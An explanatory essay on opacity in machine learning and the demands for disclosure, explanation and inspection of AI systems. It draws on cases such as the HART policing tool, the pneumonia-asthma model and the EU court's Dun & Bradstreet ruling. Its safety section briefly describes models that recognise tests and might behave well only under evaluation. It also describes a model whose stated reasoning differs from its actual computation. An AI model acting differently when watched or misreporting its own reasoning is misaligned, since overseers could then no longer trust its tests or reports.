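# Transparency requirements for AI systems and the black-box problem in machine learning

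## What a black box is and what transparency can mean

In machine learning, a system is a black box when the people relying on it can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings. Many systems in ordinary use are black boxes. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists outputs ranging from a restaurant recommendation to a refusal of bail or the award of a donor organ to another patient. The person affected often cannot find out how the system arrived at its output, and if the system learned from data, its programmers often cannot either.

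Researchers call this property opacity. It depends on the person as well as the system, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes from earlier work by Jenna Burrell. A credit model can be clear to the statistician who built it and a black box to the loan officer who reports its decisions. In the loosest sense, a system is transparent if people can understand it. People who demand transparency from AI systems may want quite different things, and much of the argument depends on which of them they mean.

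### A written rule and a trained network

Suppose a bank writes a program to decide on small loans. It has five lines:

1. Read three facts about the applicant: steady income, guarantor, arrears (missed repayments on an earlier loan).
2. If the applicant has arrears, refuse.
3. If the applicant has a steady income, approve.
4. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Anyone who can read the program can tell a refused applicant which line caused the refusal, so an applicant who thinks the rule is unfair knows what to challenge.

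A neural network does the same job with arithmetic. Each fact enters as 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the small network below, each of the two intermediate units multiplies the three inputs by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero.

| | Steady income | Guarantor | Arrears | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.7 | 0.2 |
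| Unit B | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The final score is 1.4 × A − 2.1 × B − 0.5, and the bank approves the loan if the score is above zero. For an applicant with a steady income but no guarantor or arrears, unit A outputs 1.5 and unit B outputs 0, so the score is 1.6 and the bank approves the loan. The pair 1.5 and 0 is an activation, which is the list of numbers a network holds at one point in its computation. For an applicant with a steady income, a guarantor and arrears, the units output 0.7 and 0.4, so the score is −0.36 and the bank refuses the loan.

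The network makes the same decision as the written program for all eight possible kinds of applicant. Yet none of its eleven numbers is the rule about arrears. The network refuses everyone with arrears only because of how the numbers happen to combine. If the last constant were raised from −0.5 to −0.1, the bank would start lending to people in arrears who have both an income and a guarantor.

A real network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly runs past cases through the network, compares each output with the recorded answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that the designers choose the features that describe a case, the available labels and the general family of functions to search, while the learning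 algorithm selects the decision function itself. Knowing the training procedure is therefore not enough to know what the network learned. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the philosopher Boge treats how a network learns and what it learns as separate dimensions of opacity.

With eleven numbers, the gap hardly matters, because a patient reader can work through all eight cases and recover the rule. Wood and Rebera accept that small trained models may be transparent for this reason. But current language models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), and no one can list all their possible inputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company's model Claude learns strategies for solving problems during training, and that these strategies are inscrutable to its developers.

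### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguished three sources of opacity, and most later writers start from her list. One is secrecy, where a company or a state does not disclose how a system works. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. Its maker named some of the factors in the formula but kept the calculations proprietary, as Oswald and Urwin noted in written evidence to the British Parliament in 2017. Another source is lack of expertise, where the workings are open to view but the person looking at them cannot read code or statistics.

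The remaining source of opacity is complexity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls "cognitive mismatch". Burrell thought that machine learning optimises over very many dimensions at once, without regard for whether the result suits human-scale reasoning. Neither disclosing the files nor teaching people statistics removes this opacity.

It is useful to separate the sources of opacity because each form needs its own remedy, as Burrell argued according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman describes these remedies from a lawyer's perspective. Courts can order the disclosure of trade secrets, and judges and governments already consult experts on matters too technical for them. He has no ready remedy for systems that are opaque by nature, and leaves three options: develop new forms of explanation, accept that some machine decisions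 have no explanation, or refuse to let machines make those decisions.

A system can be opaque for more than one reason, and secrecy makes it hard to tell which reasons apply. An outsider cannot know, for example, whether COMPAS uses a simple formula or one that would baffle a statistician. It can also be hard to separate lack of expertise from complexity. Wood and Rebera point to people who have all the training they need but still cannot work through a model, either because it contains too many connections or because the developer retrains it every few weeks or months, making the version under review obsolete before the review ends. They call this opacity in practice. Opacity in principle is a stronger condition, in which no human, including the developer, is in a position to understand the system.

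### Having access and understanding

Someone who uses a language model over the internet sees only the text they send and receive, while someone who holds the weights can read every number in the model and every activation it produces. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), an essay by a self-described armchair researcher, concludes from this difference that AI is not a black box. It argues that the first user lacks access, while the second can look inside the model, though the science of doing so is still young.

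Henry is right that these are separate conditions, and that complaints about black boxes often treat them as one. But the usual definition of a black box depends on whether people understand the system, so someone who has the weights may still have a black box. If we delete the column headings from the loan network, we can still recompute every output exactly, but we can't say what the third column represents. The intermediate units of a large network are unlabeled in the same way. Henry's own comparison supports this point, since he notes that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

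Researchers disagree about whether this opacity is permanent. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls it structural and enduring, and warns that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, at least in core respects. However, interpretability research, which tries to make the internal computation of neural networks readable, has made some progress. In 2025 Anthropic traced part of what happens inside Claude on short prompts, though the method caught only a fraction of the computation and took a few hours of human work for a prompt of some tens of words. This result makes the claim that nobody could ever understand any of the computation look too strong, but it is still far from an understanding of a whole model.

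### Disclosure, explanation and inspection

A requirement that a system be "transparent" can demand three things.

Disclosure means publishing facts about a system, such as its purpose, training data, test results and safeguards, without explaining how it computes. The public is entitled to disclosure because it has to judge whether an institution should use the system at all. Explanation means telling a person why the system produced a particular output. Anyone who has to live with that output, such as a refused borrower or a jailed suspect, is entitled to an explanation. Inspection means examining the internal computation to learn what it does and why. It is a job for engineers and auditors, who need access and skills that other people don't have or want.

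Oswald and Urwin, a legal scholar and the head of criminal justice at an English police force, told Parliament that how transparent police should be about a tool depends on how they use it. They said police should not publish the detailed workings of a tool used in investigations, but if a tool helps decide whether a suspect avoids prosecution, the suspect or the suspect's lawyer should be told about its use. They also said contracts should require suppliers to disclose the workings to a third party and provide an expert witness where a case requires it. Access to source code, they added, can help others test a tool for accuracy and bias, but does not by itself make the tool understandable or open to challenge.

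Disclosure also has drawbacks. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention two: people who know which features count can try to game them, and a published dataset may expose private information about the people in it.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), used by the police force Durham Constabulary, shows that one system can meet some demands for transparency without meeting others. HART forecast whether a person under arrest would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none in the following two years, and custody officers used the forecast as advice. It was a random forest of 509 decision trees, not a neural network. Each tree was a branching series of if-then questions about the case, and the forecast with the most votes among the trees became HART's forecast.

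HART did rather well on disclosure. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that it used 34 predictors, most of them about past offending, and learned from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. The paper also reports that overall accuracy fell from 68.5% in the estimate made during construction to 62.8% on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013 that the model had not seen. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, the share that HART identified fell from 72.6% to 52.7%. The makers were also open about building a preference for overestimating risk into the model, accepting about two such errors for each dangerous underestimate.

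Outsiders could use the published material to evaluate HART. Scantamburlo and colleagues calculated that random guessing in proportion to the actual outcomes would have been right about 41% of the time, so HART was clearly better than chance. They also found that the material did not give the size of the protected groups in the data, so outsiders could not check whether the errors fell more heavily on, say, one sex than the other.

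A suspect whom HART classed as high risk could have learned little about why. The forecast combined variables across hundreds of decision trees, so an officer could not honestly attribute it to any one of them, such as the suspect's postcode or an offence at nineteen. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that such a method offers no way to explain an individual decision to a citizen who has lost their liberty over it, and that even an expert would find it very hard to work out the effect of a single feature. If they are right, HART struggled to meet the minimum standard that Oswald and Urwin themselves proposed in 2017, that a public body should be able to explain the decision rule and the impact of each factor.

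Inspecting the model worked little better. Oswald and colleagues count more than 4.2 million decision points in it, each dependent on those before it. They write that even if Durham had released them all, understanding them fully would have taken a huge amount of time and effort. One question in one tree is as readable as line 2 of the loan program. According to Chesterman, a decision tree, unlike deep learning, would be transparent even if complex. That seems right for a single tree, but HART combined the votes of 509, which was too many for a reader to follow. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* attributes the decision to the resources needed to keep refining the model under ethical and legal oversight.

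Unlike HART, language models produce text that looks like an explanation. Many write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, but this text may not match the computation behind the answer. Some of that computation is non-reportable processing, meaning processing that affects what a person or model does but that they cannot put into words. When Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, it found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

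### The claims in dispute

People who argue that AI should be transparent do not all want the same thing. Scantamburlo and colleagues are concerned with legitimacy. They argue that when a state uses a machine to make decisions about people, those people need grounds to trust the decision and a practical way to distrust it, which requires disclosure and explanation. Anthropic wants to check whether a model is aligned with human values, which requires inspecting the model's mechanisms.

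Another claim is that opaque systems are less safe. The basic reason, according to Wood and Rebera, is that their behaviour is harder to predict and particular behaviours are harder, perhaps impossible, to rule out. This could be true even if nobody had a right to an explanation.

One reply to demands for explanation and disclosure is that people are opaque too. Müller reports that Zerilli and colleagues suggest critics apply a double standard, asking machines for a level of explanation that human decision-makers sometimes fail to reach. Anthropic concedes that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work. The reply is strongest against demands for explanation, where the obvious comparison is with a judge or a custody officer. It is much weaker against demands for disclosure, because a police force can publish its software's error rates whether or not its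 officers can explain their own hunches.

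## The safety case for transparency

The claim that opaque systems are less safe is older than today's neural networks. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to set brooms and buckets to work but not enough to stop them flooding the castle. She wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that people could keep control of them. Luke Muehlhauser quoted her in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He described what he called a common view, though he didn't claim the whole field held it, that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but people who can also inspect it have more ways to check.

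Nusser (2009), in *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, studied machine learning for the control of airbags, where a wrong decision can kill someone and cannot be undone. He wrote that safety experts distrust neural networks, even those that are very accurate on the available data, because it is not feasible to prove that they will perform well on all possible combinations of inputs. A tester can try all eight combinations in the small loan network, but a network with 46 yes-or-no inputs has about 70 trillion.

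### How much a clean test record proves

Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing can find faults, but only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has none. A run of clean tests can only put an upper bound on how often the system is likely to fail.

If a system passes all n tests drawn at random and independently from its uses, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails on a fraction p of its uses has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. The bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce a failure in more than 95% of such test runs. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that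 have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.0003. A system that failed at that rate would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. This hardly matters for a system that recommends restaurants.

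The limits of testing matter a great deal for an aircraft or a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began their work on the subject because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the statistical rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines in parallel would still need 340 years. This creates a difficulty for regulators. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

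### When clean tests mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that deployment resembles the tests, which is often untrue. HART, for example, was less accurate on a later year's custody events. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of x-ray machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs. A network that relies on such a clue can do well on test images from familiar equipment but much worse when a hospital buys new machines.

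An adversary can also choose the inputs. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a luggage scanner that fails to recognise a pistol if a certain shape lies next to it. If that shape appears by chance in one bag in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss the flaw. A smuggler who discovers it will pack the shape every time, so the scanner could fail on nearly all the bags that matter most.

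The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. An ordinary program treats a test differently only if a programmer has given it a way to do so. A language model responds to all the text it receives, and the text of a test may contain signs that the situation is invented. Researchers have found that current models sometimes recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, passing more tests that it recognised would provide no further evidence about its behaviour in use.

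### What inspection adds

Someone who can see how a program works can sometimes prove that it meets a specification for every possible input, which is called formal verification. According to MIRI's post, engineers have applied it to flight controls, pacemakers, compilers and operating system kernels, and chipmakers use it to avoid errors like the division bug that cost Intel $500 million.

Inspecting a program can reveal failures that testing misses. In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a program that passes serious black-box testing needs no other check. Another answered with the example of quicksort, a standard program for putting lists in order. Quicksort picks an item, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and does the same to each part. If the divisions are even, sorting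 a million items takes about 20 million comparisons. If every division leaves all the remaining items on one side, it takes about 500 billion. A tester who tries a thousand large random lists will almost certainly see only the fast behaviour, while an attacker who reads the program can construct a slow list and use it to bring the system down.

The first commenter replied that testers do not have to choose their lists at random, and that serious testing would soon expose quicksort's slow case. That is probably right, but mainly because people already know how quicksort works. The simplest version always picks the first item, which makes it slow on a list that is already in order. A tester who tries such a list is using knowledge of how the program works inside. The commenter also conceded that nobody knows how to black-box-test a system that is abstract, novel and complex, which describes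 most of the systems people now worry about.

Formal verification has serious limits of its own. Muehlhauser quotes John Fox, who worked on the safety of medical AI, as saying that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will meet. Verification is also expensive, and in one well-known software project engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system. A proof also needs an exact specification. Programmers can define exactly what it means for a list to be in order, but a hospital turns to a learned model to predict which patients will die because it cannot write down an exact rule.

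Nusser therefore proposed a weaker check. He built models out of simple submodels that each used only two or three of the inputs, so an engineer could plot each submodel and see how it behaved between and beyond the data points. If a submodel behaved strangely in a region with no data, the engineer could change the model before anyone relied on it. *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008), a paper from Siemens, calls this kind of interpretability a crucial prerequisite for safety-related uses.

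Inspection can also reveal the cause of a fault that testing has exposed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage software never sees an applicant's race. A test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants shows that the software accepts the white applicants and rejects the black applicants. If the software is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor areas where applicants were born or used to live, so the bank knows what to remove.

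Bostrom and Yudkowsky think inspection is even more important for a system that can act in almost any setting. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would lead towards winning positions. A general AI would face situations its designers never imagined, so nobody could check its behaviour in all of them, and people would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that inspecting its design might confirm that it was looking for solutions people would call ethical, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find. This would be much harder than reading a rule about addresses, because an inspector would have to recognise a goal inside the machine.

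### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a medical project from the mid-1990s that illustrates this argument. Researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

The researchers compared methods by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86. Logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. On another dataset, the networks led by about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients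 and chose logistic regression.

They did so because a third kind of model, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the project was meant to help decide whom to admit. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home because the model classified them as low-risk, they would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

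Testing the model on held-out data, the cases developers keep out of training for this purpose, could not reveal this fault. The asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so a model that gave them a low risk was correct on the test, and correcting it for use in admissions would have lowered its score. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would only have made the researchers more confident in it. The data showed who dies under the usual care, but the doctors needed to know who would die without it. Caruana (2022) therefore considers the same model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

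The fault was visible because a person could read the rule and compare it with medical knowledge that was not in the records, namely that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

A less accurate method had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, so the researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned this too. Nobody found the pattern inside the networks themselves. The researchers knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they were reluctant to use the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might learn from their survival that pregnancy lowers the risk.

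A tester could have found the asthma problem without inspecting the network's internals, by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing how the prediction changed. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on held-out accuracy than against black-box testing in general. However, the tester has to decide which entries to change. The 46 facts recorded about each patient form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a network can learn a dangerous pattern that depends on any of these combinations.

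Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model, called a GA2M, gives each feature its own curve, so a doctor can see how risk changes with age or temperature. It also includes a few pairs of features, shown as heat maps. To calculate a patient's risk, the model adds up the values from all the curves and heat maps. The values are in log odds, so a fever that adds one point raises a risk of 10% to about 23%.

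Caruana and colleagues compared it with four other methods on pneumonia and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUC on held-out patients.

| Method | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
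| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The comparison includes no neural network, but neural networks from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, which puts them roughly level with the GA2M.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its makers could correct this by deleting or redrawing a single graph. It revealed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading its rules had exposed only part of the problem. A readable model can give reason to suspect problems in an unreadable one trained on the same data, but it can't replace inspecting the unreadable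 model itself.

### Whether people can use what they see

Muehlhauser ended his post with doubts about the view he had described, including one about scale. A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to inspect, but a system of 100,000 may not be. The readmission model supports this doubt. It has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model. They say that a doctor can still understand an individual prediction, because fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. Carefully examining every term could have caught the asthma rule before any patient came to harm, but they accept that experts cannot do this for a model of this size.

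He also doubted the usual division of methods into transparent and opaque. A Bayesian network, which represents facts as points in a diagram and links them by probabilities, may be no clearer than a large neural network if it has hundreds of points that match no human concept, despite the method's reputation for being easy to read. Similarly, HART was built entirely from decision trees, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommend as easy to inspect.

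Muehlhauser remained unsure how much a system's transparency depends on the interface people use to inspect it. He mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display. Caruana and colleagues had a similar but harmless problem when they had to leave out some axis labels to fit their graphs on a page. They remark that this made the model less intelligible than a scrollable list with notes would have, although the model's calculations were the same in both formats.

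The commenter who favoured black-box testing thought that seeing the code could make reviewers worse at finding faults. Reviewers infer what a piece of code is for from its comments and variable names, so they skip tests they would otherwise have run. A function named for one job may have acquired two others, at which it fails 0.01% of the time. The commenter proposed instead that two teams each build the system without communicating. Each team would test the other's program as a black box, then review a scrambled copy of its own program while believing it to be the other team's.

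The worry about bias is reasonable, but as someone replied in the thread, it applies to people reading code and not to mechanical proof, which is not affected by encouraging names. The two-team procedure would also have failed in the pneumonia case. It catches mistakes that only one team makes, but the asthma pattern was in the data. The rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M all learned it, so two teams comparing their models would have found that the models agreed.

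Another commenter asked whether transparency was a "lost purpose", a means people pursue after forgetting its end. If the end is safety, designers could aim for outputs that are easy to check. For example, confirming that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. This is good advice where it applies, but it does not help with a decision to admit a patient to hospital, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the patient had gone home.

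### Whether transparency costs accuracy

People who accept the safety argument may still think transparency reduces accuracy too much. Nusser wrote that the methods with the best predictive performance, such as neural networks, are usually hard to interpret, while readable methods such as decision trees and linear models usually predict less well. The pneumonia researchers faced this tradeoff and chose a readable model with an AUC of 0.77 over a model with an AUC of 0.86. A less accurate model can also harm patients, so safety alone doesn't determine which model to use.

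Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says it is a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful features. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results made a larger difference, because it helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well.

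Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and a rule list that a computer learned from data in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. The two models have similar error rates. This is good evidence that courts do not need a secret product, but weaker evidence that they do not need a complex one. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS, rather than a learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be readable if its owner published it.

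Models with fewer inputs also reduce the risk of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 2% for a form with two entries.

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Limited data is usually not enough to identify one best model, so the set may be large and varied. If it is, it probably contains some simple models. Finding them can take a lot of computation. The program that produced the Broward County list minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

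Nusser and Rudin disagree less than their general statements suggest. Nusser described what was usual in 2009, then reported that his own combination of readable submodels succeeded on benchmarks and on industrial problems. The GA2M likewise closed most or all of the gap on one pneumonia dataset. But Caruana and colleagues do not report its score on the dataset where neural networks had led by 0.09, and Rudin says only that readable models "often" exist. For tabular data, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use the black box. Rudin proposes a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Under her milder alternative, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

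Large language models do not meet the conditions on which her argument rests. A loan file has named columns, so a short rule can refer to income or arrears. A language model receives a sequence of words, and whether any one word matters can depend on all the others. It makes its predictions using unnamed features that training creates inside the network. Its output also can't be divided among a few graphs, as a single risk score can. A rule list short enough to read could not hold the vocabulary, grammar and facts that a language model needs to answer arbitrary questions, even though the Rashomon argument makes it plausible that such a list can match a complex model at predicting arrests.

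Rudin discusses a partial solution for images, where rules about individual pixels would be useless. Her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It was about as accurate as the networks they derived it from. The comparisons determine the answer and are not just an explanation added afterwards. But they happen at the end of an ordinary deep network, so a reader can see that two throats count as similar without knowing how the network measured the similarity.

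Her proposed rule would therefore do little to restrict a general-purpose language model, because it applies only when someone has a readable model that performs equally well. It would still matter if a bank used a language model to approve small loans. The bank could use its table of incomes, guarantors and arrears to train a readable model on the same cases, and would have to show that the language model did better.

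## The right to reasons and what the law requires

Even if the bank shows that its language model predicts repayment better than any readable rule, an applicant it turns down can still ask why. So can a prisoner denied parole on the basis of a risk score. Many people think the institution owes the person affected an answer even if the decision was correct and the system is safe. Arguments for this view appeal to due consideration, personal autonomy or trust, and they support rather different duties.

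### Why a correct decision may still need reasons

The argument from due consideration starts from an official's duty to consider each person's case. A parole board that tossed a coin and happened to release the right prisoners would still have wronged the applicants, because it would not have considered their cases. To consider a case is to take in the relevant facts and decide because of them, and a board that gives reasons shows that it did so. If the board follows a risk score it doesn't understand, it can't tell whether the score reflects a prisoner's conduct in custody or the postcode he grew up in, so reporting the score doesn't show that anyone weighed his case.

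The board could treat the score as advice, as Durham's custody officers did with HART, and give its own reasons for the final decision. This works only if the board sometimes departs from the score. If it always follows the score and writes the reasons afterwards, they are not the reasons for its decision.

A readable system does not guarantee consideration either. The five-line loan program would refuse an applicant whose arrears came from the bank's own clerical error, without anyone looking into it. That applicant needs a person who will listen and has the power to change the outcome. Due consideration therefore supports a right to human review at least as strongly as a right to an explanation. A claim to due consideration is also more plausible for parole than for a small purchase on credit, where customers don't usually expect anyone to consider them individually.

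In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) starts from the applicant's plans instead of the official's duties. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. It selects better than any team of people or rival program, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can demand a second assessment without AI. But nobody can tell how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job doesn't know whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or whether leaving the student union for an extra maths course was a mistake. Vaassen concludes that opacity can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals, even when the system is accurate and fair. He adds that people bear less responsibility for an outcome if they couldn't have known how to influence it.

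The argument sets a modest technical standard. For Vaassen, a system is opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp what causes its outputs. A fact about an applicant is a cause if changing it, while holding the other causes fixed, changes the outcome or its probability. In the small loan network, the applicant with an income, a guarantor and arrears scored −0.36 and was refused. Without the arrears, the applicant would have scored 2.86 and the bank would have approved the loan. The bank can find this true and useful explanation by running the network twice, without understanding any of its eleven numbers.

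An applicant with arrears and neither an income nor a guarantor is harder to help. This applicant scores −4.28, and clearing the arrears would raise the score only to −1.69, so someone told only about the arrears could repay them and be refused again. With the arrears cleared, the applicant would still need an income or a guarantor, and only the applicant knows which is easier to get. Many tools report the smallest change that would have altered the decision, but, as Vaassen notes, crediting Rudin, what counts as small depends on a person's circumstances. One family may find it easier to earn more than to move to another postcode.

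The autonomy argument supports telling people what counts before they apply, since an explanation of a refusal comes too late to affect the choices that led to it. The argument also offers little to people who can't change what counted against them. A prisoner, for example, can't reduce his number of past offences. An explanation might help him find a mistake in the record, but that would help him contest the decision rather than plan his life.

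The argument from trust is that people can't reasonably trust what they don't understand. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that trust requires transparency. He also thinks current methods for opening the black box do little to make it less opaque to most observers. Together, these claims seem to leave most people unable to trust AI. He proposes focusing on the socio-technical system, meaning the people and institutions around the machine, and making that system more trustworthy.

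If transparency means an explanation of the mechanism, his premise is too strong. Vaassen mentions Alex London's point that common medical treatments often work through mechanisms that patients, doctors and researchers don't fully understand. Patients can still reasonably trust such a treatment if they know who tested it and what they found. This kind of trust depends on disclosure and is only as reliable as the institution making it.

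Explanations can also create undeserved trust in a system. Vaassen cites research in which people trusted decisions more when given a plausible explanation. But a plausible explanation can be false, as an Austrian woman found when she tried to get a phone contract.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to access their own data and,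 for such decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15 gave people a right to an explanation. In 2022 Vaassen, following earlier work by Wachter and colleagues, wrote that the article did not cover individual decisions and gave people only a vague right to learn what logic the system used. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the right more generously.

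The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

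Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna rejected her application, saying that the company had done its duty, although it had told her nothing further. She then went to another court, which noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit, while the profile that led to her being refused the contract apparently showed the opposite.

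That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

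The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the expert's list as its standard. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, which applies however complex the system is. The CJEU added that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the bank got by running the loan network twice.

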